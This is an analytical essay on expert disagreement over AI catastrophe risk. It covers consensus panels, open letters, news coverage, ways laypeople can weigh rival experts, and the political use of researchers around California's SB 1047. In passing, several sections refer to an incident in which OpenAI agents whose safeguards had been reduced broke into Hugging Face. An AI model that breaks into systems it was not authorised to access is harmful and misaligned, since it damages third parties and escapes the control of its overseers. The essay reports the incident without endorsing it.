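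According to the report, the gap between AI abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 20 per cent can both accept "may". On the IPCC's scale, the sceptic would have to write "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1 per cent) and the pessimist "unlikely" (at most 33 per cent), so they couldn't sign the same sentence and readers would see that they disagree. But the scale would also describe a 5 per cent chance of human extinction as "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring about a risk that most people would find intolerable. For this kind of harm, it would be better to print the numbers.

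Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns against relying on AI developers' assessments of their own systems but uses much evidence from developers. They suspect that the panel's emphasis on frontier models and catastrophe reflects the research interests of its most prominent members, although they don't question anyone's integrity. This suspicion is hard to test without a record of how the panel chose its topics. But at least five of its members, including Bengio, had also contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the panel repeatedly cites the 2026 edition. Lawmakers should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports, such as on the evidence dilemma, as two independent findings.

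Governments also had objections. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the technology companies out, yet four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Because governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, they left the panel to write its own. In February, the United States voted against appointing the members, calling the panel an overreach by the UN.

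Richer countries had a good reason not to have governments approve the UN panel's text, since the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it later, and the UN panel lost that advantage.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau, from nominations by governments and organisations | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
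| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees advise the chair | None, according to the panel |
| How disagreement appears | Probability terms, rival interpretations, recorded dissent | Descriptions of the competing views | A general disclaimer and a list of open questions |

### What open letters show

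An open letter takes far less time to produce than any of these reports, because the organisers only have to write a text, invite people to sign it and publish the names. It is good evidence that the signatories were willing to support the text in public. How much more it shows depends on whom the organisers asked, who declined and how much the text commits signatories to.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence of 22 words. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center, an American nonprofit, kept it short because many experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. This brought in signatures from Hinton and Bengio, and from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose companies were building advanced AI systems.

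The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Ruth and Tomas, the invented experts who agree on a 5 per cent risk but disagree about licences, could both sign it. So could someone who wants a ban and someone who wants only more research. The statement refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, but it can't support a particular bill or show what most researchers think. LeCun and Ng did not sign it, and both publicly disagreed.

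Longer texts can be just as open to interpretation. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a "prohibition" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe. But Russell, who signed it, wrote that it was a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The signatories also didn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. If Bommasani is right that the field has no process for forming one, no amount of evidence would be enough to lift the prohibition.

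Open letters usually don't show who declined to sign. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised that statement, told Fortune (2025) that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers and hadn't expected them to sign. Most organisers don't reveal whom they asked. Four hundred signatures would show near-agreement if the organisers had asked 500 people, but very little if they had asked the 20,000 researchers to whom AI Impacts wrote. Occasionally somebody explains a decision not to sign. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on AI in their subject, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) links to a post in which Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, explains why he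 didn't.

### The mathematicians and the Royal Society

Five days after that declaration, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. They expressed "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and asked the Society to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time Times Higher Education published *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*.

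The organisers tried to answer the common suspicion that warnings about AI serve the companies that make it. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see how fast AI is progressing without relying on the companies' claims. The rule against significant industry involvement excluded Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, who has worked with AI companies and probably knows their systems better than most of the signatories. He supports the letter and published Green's post on his blog.

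The signatories write that the best models now match top human mathematicians in many areas of mathematics. They infer that these models are "highly likely" to be comparably strong in other technical areas, such as cybersecurity, the control of autonomous weapons, and biological and chemical agents. They also assume that progress in those areas will be similarly fast, so that it may be too late to act by the time the public notices the danger.

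The mathematicians who signed the letter are very well qualified to assess AI's ability in mathematics, because they judge mathematical work for a living. Times Higher Education reported that an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems. The letter's argument about other fields is outside their expertise and weaker. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Computer attacks are similar, since a break-in either works or fails, and the Hugging Face incident supports the mathematicians there. A biological experiment, however, can take weeks and needs a laboratory. Two months before the letter, the UN panel had described the extent to which AI helps in making pandemic agents as poorly understood. The letter is therefore strong evidence about mathematics, reasonable evidence about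 cybersecurity and little more than an informed guess about biology.

The Royal Society doesn't appear to have answered in public. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, though, it had joined three other British academies in calling for systems to deal with both the immediate effects of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk", according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. The mathematicians were therefore asking the Society to call urgent a kind of danger it had already acknowledged. To do that, it would have to speak for roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members across all the sciences. The 42 names are too few to show whether the rest agree, and the Society's silence doesn't show it either.

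### Whether AI is ready for a consensus process

The simplest argument against a consensus process is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani accepts that they disagree widely, noting that some experts have claimed AI will replace all human labour by 2027 while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. His first reply is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through long effort. This shows that early disagreement doesn't prove a consensus process will fail, but the comparison is otherwise too optimistic, because the physics of the climate stayed the same while scientists argued, whereas AI researchers study systems that companies replace every few months.

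His other replies are better. People who disagree about the future can agree on what to measure and how to reduce their uncertainty. He cites the International AI Safety Report, which found that experts broadly accept marginal risk as the way to judge open models but disagree about how large that risk is. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also give different forecasts, and the two groups kept those forecasts while agreeing on audits and incident reporting in a joint statement.

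Consensus reports can also go out of date quickly. The UN panel published its report about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it does not cover the year's most important incident. A six-year cycle like the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. New fields such as AI need faster reporting and a wider mix of expertise than traditional panels provide, according to the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). But faster reporting leaves less time for outside review, which is a large part of what makes the IPCC's findings credible. One compromise would be for panels to seek consensus on slower-moving questions, such as how to judge whether a test is reliable, and to cover recent incidents in short bulletins that are not presented as consensus.

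The political objection is that no neutral forum exists. At the 2023 summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris wanted governments to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Bommasani concludes that the summits can't produce scientific consensus, and he hopes researchers working on technical questions at a conference could avoid this pressure. They might, but their agreement would not bind any government, whereas the IPCC's authority comes partly from the governments that approve its summaries.

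Some researchers also think that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already publishes papers on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. He is less convincing about industry influence. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership posts. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, while a decision on which tests regulators should trust would affect every large company at once. NeurIPS would need outsiders on the working group, including specialists in biology and security, who know more than most machine-learning researchers about the harms the tests are meant to detect.

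Even a modest agreement of this kind would be useful immediately. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but Bommasani observes that experts have not agreed on what those methods are. Until they do, the European Commission has to decide for itself whether a developer's tests are good enough.

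## How news reports present the disagreement and how a non-expert can weigh it

Most people learn what AI experts think from the news, not from surveys of researchers or reports by UN panels. Reporters decide whom to quote and how much space each person gets, and those choices can make a field that mostly agrees look evenly split, or a divided field look united.

### False balance

False balance is reporting that presents two positions as equally supported when they are not. It grows out of reporters' habit of giving the main sides of a political dispute, such as one over taxes, roughly equal attention. This habit protects readers from the reporter's own politics, but it misleads them about a question of fact when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

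*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) compared American news coverage of global warming with the IPCC's findings, using a sample of 636 stories published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause of the warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to the idea that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 per cent mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, which was closest to the science. The rest were split almost evenly between stories that stressed doubt about the human contribution and stories that left the doubters out.

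In 1988 and 1989 most stories about climate change emphasised the human contribution, but in 1990 balanced accounts became the norm. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. Industry groups understood that balance could help them. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations to recruit and train scientists who shared the industry's views, and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

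Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what governments should do, found 78 per cent of them balanced, and counted that balance as bias too. This part of the study is weaker. The blog Inkstain (2008) objects that it confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. How much to spend now to avoid later damage depends on values, and some of the evidence that Boykoff and Boykoff cite for agreement on action is a 1992 treaty, signed by governments rather than scientists. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) adds that in repeated surveys the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite such coverage.

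### Why it is harder to spot in coverage of AI

To call a report falsely balanced, a critic has to know how expert opinion divides. On climate change, Boykoff and Boykoff could judge this from the IPCC's reports. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of surveys with low response rates, and the division they show depends on the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so a report that gave equal room to people above and below that figure would be accurate. But 72 per cent wanted society to prioritise safety research more, so a report that described researchers as evenly split on that would be mildly misleading. Reporters have no such count of expert opinion on licensing.

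Researchers may not know where their colleagues stand. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents to their 2023 survey how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outdo people at every task. Forty-four per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot". Their forecasts varied widely, though, so some of them probably overestimated how typical their views were. A reporter who asks one researcher what the field thinks can therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

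The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) explains in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters seldom settle such questions themselves because they often lack the knowledge to judge what a scientist tells them. Quoting the scientist lets them print a claim while leaving the source responsible for it. Quoting two opposing sources also protects them from the charge of taking sides.

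The opposite error is to present one camp's view as the view of the experts. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026), a short Semafor item, cites an article by "one of the so-called godfathers of AI" and the UN's human rights chief. The headline is literally true, since some experts do warn of such a future. But a reader could easily take "experts" to mean experts in general, including LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, who disagree.

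Journalists make the same mistake in the other direction. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also criticises a Washington Post article from a week later that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from the fringes of tech culture. Weeks earlier, Hinton and Bengio had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Editorial writers are entitled to their opinions, but by then it was inaccurate to call the worry fringe.

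### Three items from 2024 and 2026

Reporters often call Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the "godfathers of AI" because the three shared a Turing Award. The label made Hinton and LeCun's exchange over SB 1047 in September 2024 look like a quarrel between equals. The two men do have similar standing, but their disagreement reveals little about how opinion is divided in their field, because a reporter could find two eminent opponents whether researchers were split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5. The pairing also leaves out Bengio, who agrees with Hinton.

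Headline writers use the label "godfather" for researchers on both sides. In 2026, Forlini's article ran under a headline about an AI "godfather" with zero concerns about human extinction (LeCun), while The Indian Express ran one about the godfather of AI calling a break-in deeply concerning (Bengio). Someone who saw only one of these headlines would get a false idea of what the field's founders think.

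The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, from September 2026, sorts people into more than two camps, including one for those in the middle and one for those whose position has shifted. The version reprinted by Business Standard lists 19 people, of whom 12 are executives or investors and 7 are politicians. It includes none of the eight researchers whose views are central to this dispute. Amodei and Hassabis trained as scientists, but the article lists them as chief executives. This selection is reasonable for an article about who holds power over AI, but it is a poor guide to what experts think.

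The map also sorts executives by whether they want to slow down or speed up, but politicians by whether they want to regulate. Those are separate questions. LeCun, for example, rejects a slowdown but accepts safety standards. The groups are also broad. Senators Sanders and Thune are both under "Regulate", although Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and Thune favours a "light touch".

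The third item is a November 2026 edition of "The Impact", a programme on TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster. In it, Aaron Scher described the AI Impacts survey. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic. He said the median researcher surveyed saw roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it".

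The number is right for the latest round, although older sources give 5 per cent. The wording differs from the survey's in two ways:

- **"Kills us all".** The question covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A future in which people survive but have lost all control over their fate would count in the survey, so the chance that AI kills everyone should be lower than the chance the respondents gave.
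- **"If we keep building it".** The question has no such condition. A respondent who expected governments to stop development in time could have given a low number for that reason, so the condition would tend to push the figure up.

The two changes have opposite effects, and nobody knows how large those effects are. Scher's summary is fair for live television, but it leaves out that half the respondents gave 10 per cent or less and that only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied.

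TVW then presented LeCun as the opposing voice. He said that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", which did not address the survey's figure on extinction. Viewers therefore heard a survey result set against one man's ranking of dangers. Another result from the same survey would have been a better counterweight, since as many respondents wanted faster progress over the next five years as wanted slower progress.

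### What researchers have found in the coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff measured how much room climate coverage gave each group of experts, but researchers have not yet done the same for AI. Content analyses of AI news so far mostly count which dangers it mentions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from several countries by type of risk and found that the share of articles on each type differed significantly between countries, except for privacy and security. Readers' ideas of which risks to worry about therefore depend partly on where they live. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a closely related study, notes that several studies have found a sharp rise in news about AI, but that nobody had explored how politicised the debate over its risks had become.

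Roe and Perkins studied British headlines about AI in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) write in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that alarmist coverage often focuses on existential risk. Critics of such coverage say it distracts from existing harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. TVW also mentioned this objection.

### What the coverage does to public opinion

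Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each person in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either extinction, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten them from real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style the same across topics. A control group read no headlines.

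The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The 0.28-point rise is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point while the others stay the same. Concern about present harms also rose slightly on the same scale, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

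The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers worry less about other problems, but they didn't test the effect of months of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That could happen even if voters worry about both kinds of risk, because ministers have limited time.

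A live event changed people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of MIRI. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 per cent lowered them. The audience chose to attend, the survey had no control group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted a month. Still, the pattern fits Field's small experiment, in which short texts barely changed AI researchers' views, and both suggest that people who have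 already thought about the question are harder to persuade.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. They say that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to mobilise over AI, so they were looking for persuasive messages rather than an accurate picture of expert opinion.

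There have been few experiments of this kind, and none of these three isolates the effect of seeing two experts contradict each other. The Harvard event came closest, but its audience heard both the talk and the conversation, so their effects can't be separated.

### How a layperson can choose between two experts

A reader who has seen Hinton and LeCun disagree must decide how much to believe each of them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone who can't judge a subject directly could have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and appraisals by people able to judge them, their interests and biases, and their past records.

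Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if a novice can't check it, and much of what experts say is esoteric. Most people can't check claims about how well a language model represents the physical world, so they can't evaluate LeCun's argument directly. They can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that the expert is practiced at debating.

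The test gives a weak result here. LeCun has to answer the point that a cyberattack needs no understanding of the physical world, and Bengio the point that OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards before they broke into Hugging Face. Both objections are easy to follow, but neither refutes the position it targets. Much of the public argument is also about the other side's psychology. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes chains in which people fear AI because of films and culture, or because it threatens their status, and one in which complacency delays safety work. A novice learns nothing about AI from any of these. The test works better on questions anyone can look up, such as whether SB 1047 would have let a developer switch off other people's copies of a model.

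**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert adds weight only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Followers who repeat whatever their teacher says add nothing, however many there are. So the fact that Hinton and Bengio make two against one is not enough, by itself, to favor their view.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious. Hinton would be 80 per cent likely to warn of it if it were serious and 40 per cent likely if it were not. Because his warning is twice as likely if the danger is serious, it doubles the reader's odds from 1:4 to 1:2. How much Bengio's agreement adds depends on how he reached it.

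| What the reader hears | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20% |
| Hinton warns | 2 | 33% |
| Bengio agrees, and would have done so even if Hinton were wrong | 2 | 33% |
| Bengio agrees, and is 1.5 times as likely to do so if Hinton is right | 3 | 43% |
| Bengio agrees, having judged entirely for himself | 4 | 50% |
| The same, and LeCun, equally reliable and independent, does not warn | 1.3 | 25% |

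On these figures, an expert stays unworried 20 per cent of the time if the danger is serious and 60 per cent of the time if it is not, so LeCun's dissent divides the odds of serious danger by three and outweighs one of the warnings. The amount Bengio's agreement adds to Hinton's warning is probably somewhere in the middle of the table's range. The three men worked together for decades and have read the same research. But Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023, weeks before Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely, so he was not simply following Hinton. LeCun disagrees despite having much the same background, which suggests that the background doesn't determine the conclusion. The opinions in larger groups of experts aren't fully independent either. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every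 task 11 years sooner than other respondents did, which suggests that shared surroundings shape researchers' forecasts.

Credentials are almost no help in choosing between the three, who all have the Turing Award. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but for his work on neural networks, not for forecasting. None of them has formal credentials in biosecurity, cyberwarfare or predicting disasters. Fame is a poor substitute because, as Jon Kåre Time explains, experts gain authority when the news quotes them, and news organisations gain authority by quoting experts. He also cites research showing that scientists cite studies covered by the New York Times more often than others of equal quality.

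**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the papers funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to discount what Huang or Altman says about regulation, but it is less help in choosing among the three researchers. LeCun chairs a company and Bengio founded a nonprofit that depends on public concern, while Hinton gave up a job at Google before he spoke out, which is a slight reason to favour him. Goldman adds that outsiders find it much harder to detect a bias shared by a whole field, and AI researchers of every opinion benefit when people think their subject is important.

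### Predictions that have come due

Goldman thought an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun's greatest success was backing neural networks when most of their colleagues thought the method was a dead end. Because all three were right about this, it can't help a reader choose between them, but their more recent forecasts differ.

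| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, November 2016: deep learning will outperform radiologists, so people should stop training them | Five years, perhaps ten | Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025; AI helps with reading scans |
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text alone will ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | None | By 2023 language models answered such questions correctly |
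| Bengio and Hinton, August 2024: leaving out SB 1047's basic measures will look like a mistake | Within a year | No catastrophe had shown this by August 2025 |
| LeCun, September 2024: the bill's supporters underestimate how hard the next steps in AI will be | None | Several of those steps came within two years |

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. LeCun can also defend his claim, since a model can answer correctly in words without the practical grasp of objects that a robot needs. But he chose the example himself and said that no amount of computing power would be enough.

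In these records, LeCun has been too pessimistic about what language models could learn. Hinton expected a new ability to change a profession much faster than it did, which is the kind of error that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. A reader could reasonably trust LeCun less on how fast AI will improve, and Hinton less on how soon an improvement will change the world. But four forecasts are very few, and people remember these ones because they went wrong. A fair comparison would include everything the three have predicted.

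The wider field has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues thought AI was 27 years away from a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium problems. If the 2026 Navier–Stokes result holds up, AI solved one of them in about three years.

Experts' track records can help a non-expert judge their forecasts of AI's abilities and, to a lesser extent, of smaller accidents, but not the most important forecasts, those of extinction. Everyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction after the event. If no catastrophe comes, Bengio could say that precautions prevented it, and LeCun could say that it was never coming.

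*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that cases like this won't reliably take a layperson from doubt to a better justified judgement, and that philosophers should give up the problem. That is close to right for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and a layperson who is still unsure after hearing Hinton and LeCun is not being lazy. But few readers need to choose one expert and believe everything that expert says. They can check what a bill contains, discount a chief executive's forecast, and use past forecasts to judge new ones about AI's abilities. Reporters could do much of this for them by printing a person's earlier predictions, with dates and results, next to each new one.

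## How lawmakers and regulators use expert disagreement

Legislators who have heard Hinton and LeCun disagree are in much the same position as other non-experts, except that they have to vote. Leaving the question open is also a choice for a legislature, because it keeps the existing law in place.

### Five uses

Politicians and officials have dealt with divided experts in five main ways, and they often combine several.

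1. **Citing a favoured expert.** A politician quotes the researcher who supports a position already taken. This shows that a serious person holds the view, but not how many others reject it.
2. **Citing the division as a reason to wait.** The politician argues that nobody should legislate until the experts agree. This makes sense if the rule is expensive and an answer is coming soon. Experts on AI risk may not agree for decades, though, and meanwhile the delay benefits whoever prefers the current law.
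3. **Commissioning a panel.** A government asks a group of experts to separate what they agree on from what they don't. The result can narrow the dispute, but the government chooses the members, and the work takes months or years.
4. **Enacting only what both sides accept.** Legislators drop the disputed parts of a bill and pass the rest. Such laws are easier to pass and harder to repeal, but they may be too weak to prevent the harm that one side fears.
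5. **Leaving the question to an agency.** The law sets a general duty, and officials fill in the details, such as which models it covers. Officials can revise a rule faster than a legislature can, but the experts then carry on the same argument in front of them, with fewer people watching.

### Honest brokers and disputes about values

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes experts who choose to act as issue advocates, arguing for a particular option, from those who choose to act as honest brokers, widening the range of options put to decision makers. Suppose a governor asks two scientists what to do about an AI model that might help criminals attack power grids. The advocate recommends licensing such models and explains why. The honest broker describes the likely effects of licensing, compulsory audits, incident reporting and better grid security,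 and leaves the choice to the governor. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as though it followed from the science alone.

Pielke also contrasts two kinds of dispute. People who learn that a tornado is approaching all want to survive, so good information about its path settles what they should do. People who disagree about abortion have different values, so no scientific finding will settle their argument. The dispute over frontier AI includes both kinds. Maya and Jonas, the invented experts who differ over a $1 billion safety rule, want the same thing, and a reliable estimate of the danger would settle their votes. Ruth and Tomas already agree on the danger but differ over who should hold power, so that estimate would not settle their disagreement.

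In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argues that more science can prolong a dispute about values. He gives three reasons, drawing on climate change, genetically modified food and nuclear waste. Nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound facts that support its position. Scientists in different disciplines study different parts of a problem, and their approaches tend to go with different values. Much of what people call uncertainty is therefore a failure of these disciplines' findings to fit together, and further research can add to it. Sarewitz concludes that people have to debate their values openly through politics before science can do much to resolve the problem.

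His argument fits the dispute over open models well. A security specialist studies what attackers could do with a model that nobody can withdraw, and an economist studies the firms that would lose access to it. Both can be right, and more papers of each kind would give both sides more to cite. The argument fits less well where people share a goal but lack a fact, as Maya and Jonas do. A legislature could apply it by first deciding how much risk to accept and who should bear it, then asking researchers which rules would keep the risk within that limit.

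### How politicians cited researchers against SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on 7 August 2024, the day after Li's article against SB 1047 appeared. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she made the same objection to the "kill switch" as Li and also overlooked the exemption for downloaded copies.

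Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She cited a 2024 paper on open models by Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others, who found that researchers did not yet know enough to say how much risk open models add in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That finding is a reason for more studies, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

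CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted Li and Lofgren in an article that week, along with a statement against the bill by academic researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited Lofgren's letter in the footnotes of its own veto request. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* cites another letter from House members. Counting each of these documents as a separate judgement on the bill would have overestimated how many experts opposed it.

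Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House sent a further letter on 15 August, urging Newsom to veto the bill. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, according to GovTech. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported.

Four days after the veto request, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly, citing expert disagreement as a reason to wait. Anna Eshoo represented part of Silicon Valley at the time. The two pointed to "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" over the field's scope, categories and definitions, and concluded that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

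The sources Lofgren and Eshoo cited support less than they claimed. One is a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who argue that safety researchers should take a broader view of how AI systems fail in practice. This criticizes the field's focus and is compatible with strict rules. Another, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that some apparently sudden jumps in AI ability result from how researchers score their tests. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that it had debunked reports of emerging general intelligence, but an ability that grows smoothly can still become dangerous. They argued more convincingly in the same letter that the standards and tests the bill relied on were underdeveloped. Researchers on both sides accept that testing is immature, which bears directly on whether developers could have complied.

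*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), published on a website run by the bill's supporters, disputes several of Lofgren's claims. Supporters relied on the letter by Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell much as opponents relied on Li's article.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He did not name any researchers or mention their disagreement in his message to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, such as whether the system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory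 analysis" of AI systems and their abilities.

The first two objections are in tension, since one implies that the bill covered too few models and the other that it covered too many uses. A law could avoid both by regulating dangerous uses of models of any size, which is close to what Ng wanted, but it would miss accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

The demand for empirical analysis resembles the high bar that Bommasani, Li and others had proposed days earlier. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought the state had no role. Lofgren took a narrower view of the state's role. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that the federal government should handle the issue and that Congress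 was already "moving on AI governance".

Newsom and Lofgren both wrote of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". His staff may have read her letter, or both may have taken the phrase from the same source. Either way, the shared wording doesn't show that her letter changed his mind.

### The working group and its report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Fortune noted that Li's start-up had raised $230 million.

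The group's leaders had similar views on evidence. Li and Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's two lead writers, had co-written the 2024 paper with fifteen others. It asked for strong evidence before costly rules. Cuéllar, Chayes and the other lead writer, Scott Singer, were the three new co-authors on the 2025 version in Science. Newsom had therefore chosen a panel likely to favour disclosure and to be cautious about heavier duties. The draft's reviewers were more varied. They included Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter for SB 1047, and Narayanan, who had doubts about restricting models. Raji, whose work Lofgren and Eshoo had cited against the bill, joined the writing group.

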